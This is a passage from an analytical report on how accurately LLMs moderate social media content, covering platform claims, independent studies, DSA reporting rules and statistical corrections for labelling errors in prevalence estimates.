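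Meta's prevalence figures are a partial check on missed violations, because users can still see those violations and the prevalence sample can therefore include them. If Meta stopped enforcing a policy, the prevalence of violations would probably rise. But prevalence also depends on how much violating material people post and how widely it spreads. Sensitivity can't be calculated by combining prevalence with the precision figure, because prevalence is measured in views and precision in items.

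### Meta's claims for its LLMs

Meta has made more specific claims about its newer AI systems, all of them relative. Meta reported early test results in March 2026 for three kinds of violation:

- For adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- For scams that trick people into revealing their login details, it found 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught.
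- For impersonation of well-known people, it reduced user reports by 80%.

The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both kinds of error. If people and the AI judged the same content, the people must have caught less than half of the violations, since the AI can't have caught more than all of them. The 5,000 scam attempts are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there were in total and how many harmless messages the AI blocked. The drop in user reports suggests that users saw less impersonation, but it doesn't show how many genuine accounts the AI misclassified as impostors.

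Meta's broadest claim, made to the Guardian in November, is that its AI moderation makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finds 10% more violations. The statement that Harrison Dupré quotes attributes these figures to "the latest tests", but the Financial Times had already reported them in June, from internal tests, according to the German technology site heise in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

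Wrongful removals could have gone up or down, depending on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers judge posts that include 1,000 violations. They catch 800, miss 200 and wrongly remove 200 harmless posts. An LLM that finds 10% more violations would catch 880 and miss 120.

| Meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" | Missed violations | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, for comparison | 200 | 200 | 80% |
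| 13% fewer wrongful removals | 120 | 174 | 83% |
| 13% fewer errors of both kinds | 120 | 228 | 79% |

On the last reading, the LLM would remove 14% more harmless posts than the humans would. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which fits the reading about wrongful removals better but does not confirm it.

It is also unclear which model the figures are for. According to heise, Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one would be a poor guide to the other, given how much the models in Pinterest's comparison differed.

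Meta says it deploys an AI system only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in all tests. heise reports internal complaints that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few metrics to judge performance, which Meta denies. Employees quoted by Harrison Dupré say the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, so an average error rate could hide higher rates in those languages. Neither Meta's statement nor the employees' accounts include an error rate.

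By June, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, according to the Financial Times report. Meta's overall precision did not fall during the first half of the year, which is some evidence against a widespread rise in wrongful removals. They could still have risen in a smaller policy area or language.

### Measuring prevalence with AI

Meta is also changing how it measures what its enforcement misses. In March 2026, it announced the use of AI to measure prevalence and said its next reports would reflect the change. In the next report, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the drop to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement.

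That explanation is plausible, but the fall spans the period in which Meta planned to introduce AI into the measurement. If the false positive rate of the labeling dropped by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 in 10,000 harmless items, it would produce almost the same fall even if users saw just as much nudity as before. Meta could separate the two explanations by labeling the same sample with both the old and the new method. Publishing the AI's sensitivity and false positive rate on that sample would also help readers judge later changes.

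### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error" for their automated tools. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break the indicators down by official EU language. They report twice a year, and Meta moved its other transparency reports to the same schedule in 2026.

Because the Act leaves these terms undefined, a platform can choose a flattering measure. In the example with 100,000 posts from the start of this report, the labeller flagged 1,445 posts, of which 995 were harmless. Suppose the platform removes all 1,445, a tenth of the users whose harmless posts it removed appeal, and all of them succeed. The platform then reverses about 100 removals. It could describe the same system in several ways:

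| Possible "accuracy" | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that were right | 99% | Nearly all of them are harmless posts left alone |
| Share of removals not reversed on appeal | 93% | Wrongful removals that nobody contested |
| Precision | 31% | Violations that stayed up |
| Sensitivity | 90% | Harmless posts that were removed |

Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report both precision and recall (sensitivity). A platform can improve either one at the other's expense, so a regulator who sees only one can't tell an improvement from a change in strictness.

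Pinterest and Meta have each published figures that cover part of this, Pinterest in research papers and Meta in announcements and reports. These figures do not come from filings under the Act.

| | Pinterest | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| **What it tested** | Single LLMs and votes of three | Its whole enforcement system, and unnamed AI systems |
| **Sensitivity** | Difference from a single human review | 10% more violations found than by humans |
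| **False alarms** | Difference in false positive rate | Less than 0.1% of all content wrongly removed |
| **Precision** | Difference, on gold sets | About 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |
| **Prevalence** | Confidential | Published by policy area |

Pinterest's figures are more useful for comparing models, because the labellers within each policy area were tested on the same gold set. Meta's precision figure has the advantage of being an absolute rate measured on live content. Neither company's figures include an LLM's sensitivity on live content.

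The main practical objection to requiring platforms to report sensitivity is the amount of expert review it would take. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points could take about 25,000 expert reviews of unflagged posts for one policy. Repeating this for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 600,000 reviews. Platforms might also object that publishing sensitivity by language would show abusers where moderation is weak.

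Both objections concern the form of the report more than the choice of measure. A platform could publish sensitivity for the EU as a whole and give regulators the figures for each language in confidence. It could also use a smaller sample and report the uncertainty. In the budget worked out earlier, finding no misses in 1,500 unflagged posts showed only that sensitivity was probably at least 69%. That bound is weak, but a labeller that never flagged anything could not reach it, even though it could report an accuracy of 99.5%.

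## What error rates do independent studies find?

Independent researchers have published absolute error rates for named LLMs, which Pinterest and Meta have not. Across four studies from 2026, sensitivity ranges from 28% to 98% and the false positive rate from 0% to 85%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests rather than the models. None of the four studies used trained policy specialists to label its whole test set.

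### Two tests on Bluesky

Bluesky's posts and moderation labels are public, so outsiders can compare an LLM's decisions with the platform's. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven LLMs 3,306 English text posts and Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky's moderators provided the reference labels. Two of the researchers also labelled posts to see how often people agree.

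The LLMs agreed with the moderators on 84% to 98% of posts. On rudeness, they agreed with the moderators 84% to 91% of the time, while the human labellers agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time. An LLM therefore agreed with the moderators about rudeness about as often as another person would.

On posts where all the human labels matched, the LLMs caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others. For intolerance and threats, they wrongly flagged at most 2%, but most of the LLMs missed more violations, with sensitivity as low as 72%. These rates overstate the LLMs' accuracy because they exclude posts where the human labels differed.

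Some of the flags came from the content filter in Microsoft's cloud service, not from the LLMs. In the threat test, the filter blocked 255 posts before GPT-5 could answer and 324 before GPT-4o could, and Chou and colleagues counted every blocked post as flagged. The scores therefore measure each model combined with Microsoft's filter, and the same model could score differently through another provider.

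*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models on Bluesky posts, 4,000 of which its researchers labelled themselves, without expert moderators. The models were given Bluesky's published policy and detailed labelling rules, about 3,000 words in total. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe ones with a precision of 55%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught 58% with a precision of 31%. These figures imply false positive rates of about 1.5% for Gemini and 3.6% for GPT-5.6. Only 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so the 95% interval around Gemini's 67% runs from roughly 48% to 81%.

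Bluesky's own labels covered 12% of the unsafe posts in the random sample. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a post is harmless. A study that treated every unlabelled post as harmless would count some correct flags as false alarms.

### Older datasets and crowd labels

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven older datasets. The items include prompts to chatbots, chatbot answers and statements about social groups. Hu kept each dataset's original labels, so the reference labels have mixed origins and follow several definitions of harm.

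The six general-purpose models in the main comparison wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average, but their individual rates varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and without it the average falls to about 22%. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful items. All six are fairly small models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu tested for reference, wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%.

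The October study *"You" Is Not Toxic* used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, with crowd workers' majority votes as the reference. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 caught 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. When the researchers made seven LLMs flag as many comments as the crowd did, the LLMs' agreement with the majority votes ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.33. A single crowd worker, compared with the majority of the others, reached 0.43.

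| Test | Reference | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues: rudeness, unanimous posts | Platform moderators and two researchers | 95–98% | 4–9% |
| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*: random posts, four leading models | Researchers | 58–67% | about 1.5–3.6% |
| Hu: six general-purpose models | Labels from older datasets | 46–93% | 10–85% |
| *"You" Is Not Toxic*: Haiku and Sonnet, own threshold | Crowd | 65–75% | 19–23% |
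| *"You" Is Not Toxic*: seven LLMs, crowd's flagging rate | Crowd | 28–38% | 5–6% |

### Why the results are so far apart

The last two rows of the table show the effect of the threshold. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 caught 75% of toxic comments when it flagged every comment it classified as toxic. When the researchers had it score each comment from 0 to 100 and flagged only the highest scores, it caught 38%, and its false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. Youden's J dropped from 0.51 to 0.33, while kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.33, so the first setting is better by Youden's J and the second is better by kappa. Kappa gives more weight to false positives when toxic comments are rare.

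The wording of the question can matter as much. *"You" Is Not Toxic* includes a test on Reddit and Gab conversations in which annotators had marked hate speech. Haiku flagged 33% of the non-hateful posts on Reddit and 38% on Gab when asked whether each post was toxic, but only 6% and 13% when asked whether it was hate speech. Many of the extra flags may have been correct, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful, but they count as errors against labels that mark only hate speech.

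Giving models more policy text also reduced over-flagging on Bluesky. Models given only category names and short descriptions flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules, which set out each category's scope and exceptions, roughly halved the share they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

When the researchers replaced the detailed policy with ten typical examples of past decisions per category, the sensitivity of Google's open model Gemma 4 on random posts rose from 67% to 92%. Its false positive rate also rose, from about 2.6% to 5%.

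Even the order of the answers can affect which errors a model makes. In Hu's prompt, option A meant flagging and option B meant not flagging. Swapping the letters reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, while rewording the policy reversed it in only one.

Some of the disagreement arises because the categories are ambiguous, as the human agreement on rudeness shows. Noisy reference labels also lower the scores. On Civil Comments, a single crowd worker caught only 60% of the comments that most other workers called toxic, so a labeller with a sensitivity of 60% may be no worse than a typical rater.

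But noise alone can't explain the LLMs' low kappas. Detoxify, an older and much smaller classifier, reached a kappa of 0.50 on the same comments when it flagged the same share of them as the crowd did. Its developers had trained it on different data, from Google's Jigsaw unit. The LLMs seem to apply a different idea of toxicity from the crowd's. That could be a fault or a better reading of the definition, and crowd labels can't show which.

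### From a balanced benchmark to live posts

Half of Hu's items are harmful, so precision would be lower on content where violations are rarer. GPT-5.4 mini had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a false positive rate of 9.7%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 items with different shares of violations.

| Violating items | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the benchmark | 40,300 | 4,850 | 89% |
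| 2.7%, as in the random Bluesky posts | 2,176 | 9,438 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 403 | 9,652 | 4% |

The true figure for live posts may be better than 4%, because harmless posts on a platform are usually easier to recognise than those in a benchmark. Gemma 4's results on the four sets of Bluesky posts show how large this effect can be. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

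| 1,000 posts from each source | Unsafe | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Random posts | 2.7% | 67% | about 3% | 42% |
| Unlabelled posts similar to labelled ones | 34.6% | 88% | about 16% | 75% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 97% | about 74% | 87% |

The model, policy and prompt were the same throughout. The last row has the highest precision, despite also having the highest false positive rate, because that set contains so few harmless posts. Bluesky's own system had already flagged those harmless posts, wrongly in the researchers' view. Sensitivity also changes, from 67% to 97%, perhaps because posts that a platform has already caught tend to be more obvious violations.

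A platform therefore can't take either rate from a benchmark and apply it to its own traffic. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a labeller that catches 80.6% of violations needs a false positive rate of about 0.4% for half its flags to be correct. All four leading models had much higher false positive rates on random Bluesky posts.

### General models and guard models

Guard models are LLMs trained to detect unsafe content, usually in conversations with chatbots. In Hu's comparison, all four guard models had false positive rates below the general-purpose models' average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it was bound to miss many harms outside those four.

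The Bluesky results suggest the opposite. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares two guard models with the general-purpose models they are based on, which helps isolate the effect of the extra training. These figures are for the random posts, and the false positive rates are again derived from the published results.

| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 42% | about 11% |
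| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50% | about 6% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 83% | about 5% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 96% | about 33% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 88% | about 8% |

Llama Guard 4 was worse than its parent model on both measures, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Shieldstral, which its developers designed to follow any policy, caught slightly more violations than Mistral but raised about four times as many false alarms. With its own policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which the researchers considered unsafe.

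The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hu's average for general-purpose models includes Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged nearly everything. GPT-5.4 mini did better than that average without special training. Hu's items also include many chatbot prompts, the kind of text developers build guard models for, and two of the guard models were trained on data that overlaps with the test. For a social media policy, the Bluesky comparison is more relevant, although it covers only two guard models and few unsafe posts.

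The case for extra training is strongest in specialist subjects. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 2,275 test items about finance, medicine and law. One is a request for ways to obscure large "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request could help someone mislead investors. A labeller unfamiliar with the term could easily mark the request as safe.

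On the prompts in this test, OpenAI's moderation classifier had an F1 of 0.5%, so it caught almost none of the harmful ones. The guard model WildGuard reached 84%, and ExpGuard, which Choi and colleagues trained for these subjects, reached 93%. ExpGuard had an advantage because LLMs generated its specialist training data in much the same way as they generated the test items. Choi and colleagues give no separate false positive rates and tested no general-purpose LLMs. Experts checked only the financial labels, and three LLMs supplied the rest.

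### Where errors concentrate

Direct address is the best-documented trigger for false alarms. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless news comments without the word "you" or a related form, but 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker's rate rose only from 6% to 10%. To test whether the word itself was responsible, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in harmless replies deep in a discussion, and Haiku's flagging rate fell from 28% to 20%. A platform that checks a labeller only on standalone posts could miss this problem, since people address one another mostly in replies.

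Mentions of identity can also trigger false alarms. In one of Hu's examples, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites earlier research in which hate speech classifiers relied on identity terms and gave disproportionate scores to some dialects. Hu does not break errors down by group or dialect, so it is unclear how common these problems are among the newer models.

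Classifiers can also miss hateful statements that contain no slurs. OLMo 2, for example, did not flag a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The lower sensitivity for intolerance in Chou and colleagues' test may have a similar cause, though they attribute it more generally to how Bluesky defines and reviews each category.

More context doesn't reliably help an LLM. When new raters judged about 9,900 replies from Civil Comments together with the comments they answered, they called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for raters who saw the replies alone. Haiku flagged 31% of all the replies even with the earlier comment in view. Context also led Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to miss some violations. It caught 27% of toxic replies to civil comments but only 17% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Neither Bluesky study tested the effect of context, because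 Chou and colleagues excluded replies and the other team judged each post on its own.

There is much less evidence about languages other than English. Chou and colleagues, Hu, and Choi and colleagues all used English content, so their results cannot confirm or rule out the weakness in other languages that Meta's employees described.

A model's stated or calculated confidence can help find its errors, but this works better for some models than others. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of each model's decisions to human reviewers. In the other half, the error rate was 8% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 17% for all its decisions, and 25% for OLMo 2, compared with 32%.

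### The right flag for the wrong rule

A classifier can detect every violation and still assign some to the wrong rule. Suppose 60 posts are rude and another 40 are intolerant. The classifier flags all 100 but labels 30 of the intolerant posts as rude. Its sensitivity is 100% for violations overall but only 25% for intolerance. These mislabelled posts matter if the penalties differ, if users are entitled to an explanation, or if the platform publishes a separate figure for each rule.

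Mazzoni and Failla score two decisions separately, whether a post breaks any rule and which rule it breaks. One of their datasets pairs two comments from the same Reddit discussion, only one of which breaks a named community rule. To get full credit, a model has to classify the compliant comment as allowed and choose the correct rule for the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether LLMs can apply two rules separately to the same text, one covering harmful intent and the other covering usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it breaks only the first rule, because it contains no instructions, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

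When the correct answers under the two rules differed, the four models got both right on 6% to 17% of user messages to chatbots and 25% to 31% of items from Civil Comments. These figures are approximate because the reference labels were machine-generated. In a check of 200 items, the majority of five human annotators agreed with 84% of the intent labels and 98% of the instruction labels. The annotators were language technology researchers, not policy specialists.

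Models also disagree about which rule applies. On posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same category, but Qwen often labelled adult content pornography when Gemma chose a milder category. Both flagged a crude insult aimed at Christians, but Gemma classified it as intolerance and Qwen classified it as rudeness.

Sometimes there may be no single correct rule. When two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). Mazzoni and Failla excluded 175 sentences from a hate speech dataset because each broke more than one policy and their test allowed only one answer. A gold set could instead record every rule that any expert considers applicable, so that a labeller loses credit only for citing a rule not on the list.

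## How do labelling errors distort a measured violation rate, and can this be corrected?

When a platform uses a labeller to estimate prevalence, the figure it gets is the share of items that the labeller flags. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. If θ is the true prevalence, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

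The term r × θ is the share of all items that are violations the labeller flags, and f × (1 − θ) is the share that are harmless items it wrongly flags.

Dobi and colleagues use this formula to show that false positives can inflate the measured rate when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million posts violate a policy, and a labeller has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. It catches 900 of the 1,000 violating posts and wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, which overstates the true rate by 90%.

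### Why false positives dominate

Dividing the error by the true prevalence gives the relative error:

relative error ≈ f / θ − (1 − r + f)

Misses can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, because a labeller can't miss more violations than there are. False positives can raise it by much more, since f / θ grows without limit as violations become rarer. The table shows the same labeller at different prevalences.

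| True prevalence | Measured rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +990% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | +10% |
| 1% | 1.0% | about 0 |
| 5% | 4.6% | −8% |

The two kinds of error cancel when prevalence equals f / (1 − r + f), which is about 1% here. The labeller overstates prevalence below that point and understates it above.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, better sensitivity moves the published figure further from the true rate. A labeller that caught half the violations would give a published figure of 0.15%, and one that caught all of them would give 0.20%.

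Labelling errors also make changes in prevalence look smaller. The measured rate equals f + J × θ, where f is the false positive rate, θ is the true prevalence and J is Youden's J (sensitivity minus f), so it can't fall below f however few violations remain. If true prevalence halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate falls only from 0.19% to 0.145%, or by 24%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

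If the platform knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for the true prevalence:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it subtracts 0.1% from 0.19% and divides by 0.899, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%.

In practice, the platform has to estimate the error rates from expert labels. Suppose it estimates the false positive rate from 3,000 clean items. If the true rate is 0.1%, the labeller will wrongly flag three of them on average, but it could easily flag one or five by chance.

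| Errors in 3,000 clean items | Estimated false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.20% | below zero |

About one sample in twelve would contain six or more errors and give an impossible negative prevalence. With three errors, the exact 95% interval for the false positive rate is 0.02% to 0.29%. The corrected prevalence could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.19%, which is roughly the uncorrected figure.

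The variance formula used earlier to divide expert labels shows where this uncertainty comes from. In full, as Lee and colleagues give it, the formula has one more term, V:

variance = (V + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r) / m₁) / J²

V is the variance of the measured rate, p. For a simple random sample of n LLM labels, V = p(1 − p) / n. The shares below are for 50,000 LLM labels, 3,000 expert-labelled clean items (m₀) and 300 violating ones (m₁).

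| Term | Source of uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| V | Which items the LLM happened to label | 10% |
| (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ | The estimated false positive rate | 90% |
| θ² × r(1 − r) / m₁ | The estimated sensitivity | under 0.1% |

Dividing by J² increases all three terms because the correction scales up the signal that remains after labelling errors. In this example, the estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% margin of ±0.13 percentage points. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small counts, the interval runs from 0 to 0.22%.

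Buying more LLM labels would reduce only the first term. Expert labels help most on posts that the labeller flagged, as in the budget calculations earlier. The same correction can be written as

θ = measured rate × precision / sensitivity

If experts reviewed 200 random flagged posts and confirmed 95, precision would be between 41% and 54%, and the corrected prevalence between about 0.09% and 0.11%. This range is calculated with sensitivity fixed at 90%. Precision changes with prevalence, so it must come from the same period and content as the measured rate.

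### Prediction-powered inference

A platform can also correct the total without estimating sensitivity or the false positive rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Experts label a random sample of the same content, and the platform subtracts the labeller's average error on that sample from the measured rate:

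corrected rate = measured rate − average of (LLM label − expert label)

Suppose experts label 20,000 random posts and mark 20 as violating. The LLM labeller flags 38 of the same posts, 18 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 20 and misses 2. Its count is therefore 18 too high, which is 0.09% of the sample. Subtracting this from the measured rate of 0.19% gives a corrected rate of 0.10%.

The method is unbiased even if the labeller is poor, because it uses the expert sample to estimate the labeller's average error, whatever its cause. The interval's width depends mainly on how often the labeller and the experts disagree. In this example they disagree on 22 posts, more than the 20 violations, so using the LLM makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the expert labels alone.

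A refined version, usually called PPI++, avoids this by giving the LLM labels an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected rate = expert rate + λ × (measured rate − labeller's rate on the expert sample)

With λ = 0 the LLM labels don't affect the estimate, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than with human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.47, close to the labeller's precision, so each flag counts as roughly half a violation. Kim's method for combining expert and LLM labels, described earlier, uses the same principle.

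### Which method is more precise?

The table compares the 95% margins for the same 20,000 randomly sampled expert labels, assuming unlimited LLM labels.

| Method | Margin around a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.051 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.046 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±0.044 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.033 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the three corrections holds generally in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, it also shows that the version with the best λ has the smallest variance any standard method can achieve with the same data.

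At a sensitivity of 90% and a low prevalence, the Rogan–Gladen correction improves on expert labels alone only if the false positive rate is below about 72% of the prevalence. For prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, the limit is about 90% of the prevalence. The labeller in the example exceeds both limits because its false positive rate equals the prevalence.

The gap between the methods can be much wider than in this table. Chen and colleagues tested them on human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, with two LLMs as judges and human labels for a tenth of the data. Intervals from the version with the best λ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, most of the possible range. But the LLM judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and people chose each answer about half the time. Switching methods helps less for a content labeller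 with a J of 0.9 and a prevalence of 0.1%.

An adjustable λ doesn't guarantee a useful gain in small samples either. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ with 100 to 500 human labels and found only a marginal improvement, because the LLM's preferences correlated weakly with people's. For rare violations, even 20,000 random posts contain about 20 positives, so the estimate of the best λ will be noisy.

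Both corrections treat the expert labels as the truth. If experts wrongly mark harmless posts as violating, the corrected rate will include those mistakes.

### When the expert labels come from elsewhere

Prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen but has stricter requirements for its expert sample. It assumes that the labeller's average error is the same in the expert sample as in the content the platform is measuring. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same, so the prevalence of violations can differ between the two.

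Prediction-powered inference and Rogan–Gladen give very different estimates if a platform uses its gold set. Suppose half the gold items are violations and the labeller has the same error rates on them as on live posts. It flags 45.05% of the gold set, 4.95 points below the true 50%. Prediction-powered inference would add those 4.95 points to the live figure of 0.19% and arrive at 5.1%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.1%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues varied the share of positives in the expert-labelled data while holding the labeller's error rates constant, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

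This advantage is smaller in practice because gold sets usually differ from live posts in difficulty as well as prevalence. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of the gold set's harmless items but only 0.1% of live ones, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative, because it subtracts 1% from a measured rate of 0.19%. Such gaps can be very large, as one model's results on different sets of Bluesky posts showed earlier.

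Popularity can cause the same problem in a prevalence figure based on views. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless posts but those posts account for 0.1% of harmless views, correcting with the per-post rate gives a prevalence of 0.16% instead of 0.10%. Pinterest avoids this by weighting its error rates by views, as described earlier.

Rogan–Gladen also lets a platform save expert labels by measuring the labeller's error rates once and applying them to later months or other markets, provided the rates haven't changed. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference doesn't remove this condition. With labels from a source with a different prevalence, it stays unbiased only if λ is set to 1 / J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen, with the same loss of precision.

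### When a correction is worse than none

Fiedler's main warning is about error rates borrowed from one source and applied to another. If the borrowed rates are wrong, the corrected figure is off by

bias = (θ × Δr + (1 − θ) × Δf) / J

where Δr and Δf are the true sensitivity and false positive rate minus the borrowed ones, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. A low J magnifies any mismatch.

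Fiedler simulated comparisons between two AI models graded by the same LLM, whose J was 0.3 on one of the models. Applying one set of error rates to both models worked worse as the grader's true J values for the two models moved apart. When they differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often.

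The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test, mentioned earlier. Another grader, the LLM Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
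| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate expert labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Without a correction, the grader rated the wrong model as better. Correcting with error rates borrowed from Qwen more than doubled this mistake, and the true value fell well outside the interval. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and the true value was again outside the interval.

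Comparing J between the two sources would have given a clear warning in biology but a less clear one in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Correction can also exaggerate a false trend in content labelling, even when J is high. Suppose the labeller's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15% while true prevalence stays at 0.1%. The uncorrected figure rises from 0.19% to 0.24% (a 26% increase). If the platform keeps correcting with the old error rates, its figure rises from 0.10% to 0.16% (a 56% increase). The corrected level is still closer to the truth, but the percentage increase is about twice as large because the correction has subtracted most of the original baseline. J hardly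 changes in this example, from 0.899 to 0.8985, so a platform should compare the false positive rate with the prevalence as well as checking J.

### Reading OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo used OpenAI's user count to convert these percentages into about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

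OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect when conversations are so rare, and that these estimates may change materially. It added in a footnote that the system has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall. It compared this with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

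But OpenAI gave no values for precision, recall or the false positive rate, and no confidence intervals. It also didn't say whether it had corrected the percentages for labelling errors. If the percentages are the share of users that the system flagged, the true shares depend heavily on the unreported error rates. The following error rates are hypothetical.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate per user | True share behind 0.15% | True share behind 0.07% |
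|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.04% |

Across these four cases, the number of people with indicators of suicidal planning ranges from about 900,000 to 2.2 million a week. For psychosis or mania, it ranges from about 180,000 to 960,000. The psychosis or mania figure is more sensitive to false positives because it is smaller, so the same false positive rate accounts for more of it. Missed conversations could also make the published figures too low, although the footnote may leave the impression that they are too high.

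False alarms can affect a larger share of users than of messages. Gizmodo's article puts weekly traffic at about 18 billion messages, or roughly 22 per user. Suppose OpenAI counted a user as soon as the system flagged one message, and the system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 20,000. If these errors fell on users at random, they would affect about 0.11% of users every week. They would probably cluster among people who often discuss difficult subjects, so fewer users would be affected. OpenAI doesn't explain how it converts flagged text into a count of users, and an error rate for messages would not be enough to correct that count.

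The estimates are therefore best read as orders of magnitude. They suggest that such conversations are a small share of ChatGPT's use but involve a great many people. They don't reliably show that signs of suicidal planning are twice as common as signs of psychosis or mania, since the system's error rates may differ between the two. OpenAI also cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable. A later figure of 0.10% could mean that fewer users are in distress or only that there are fewer false positives.

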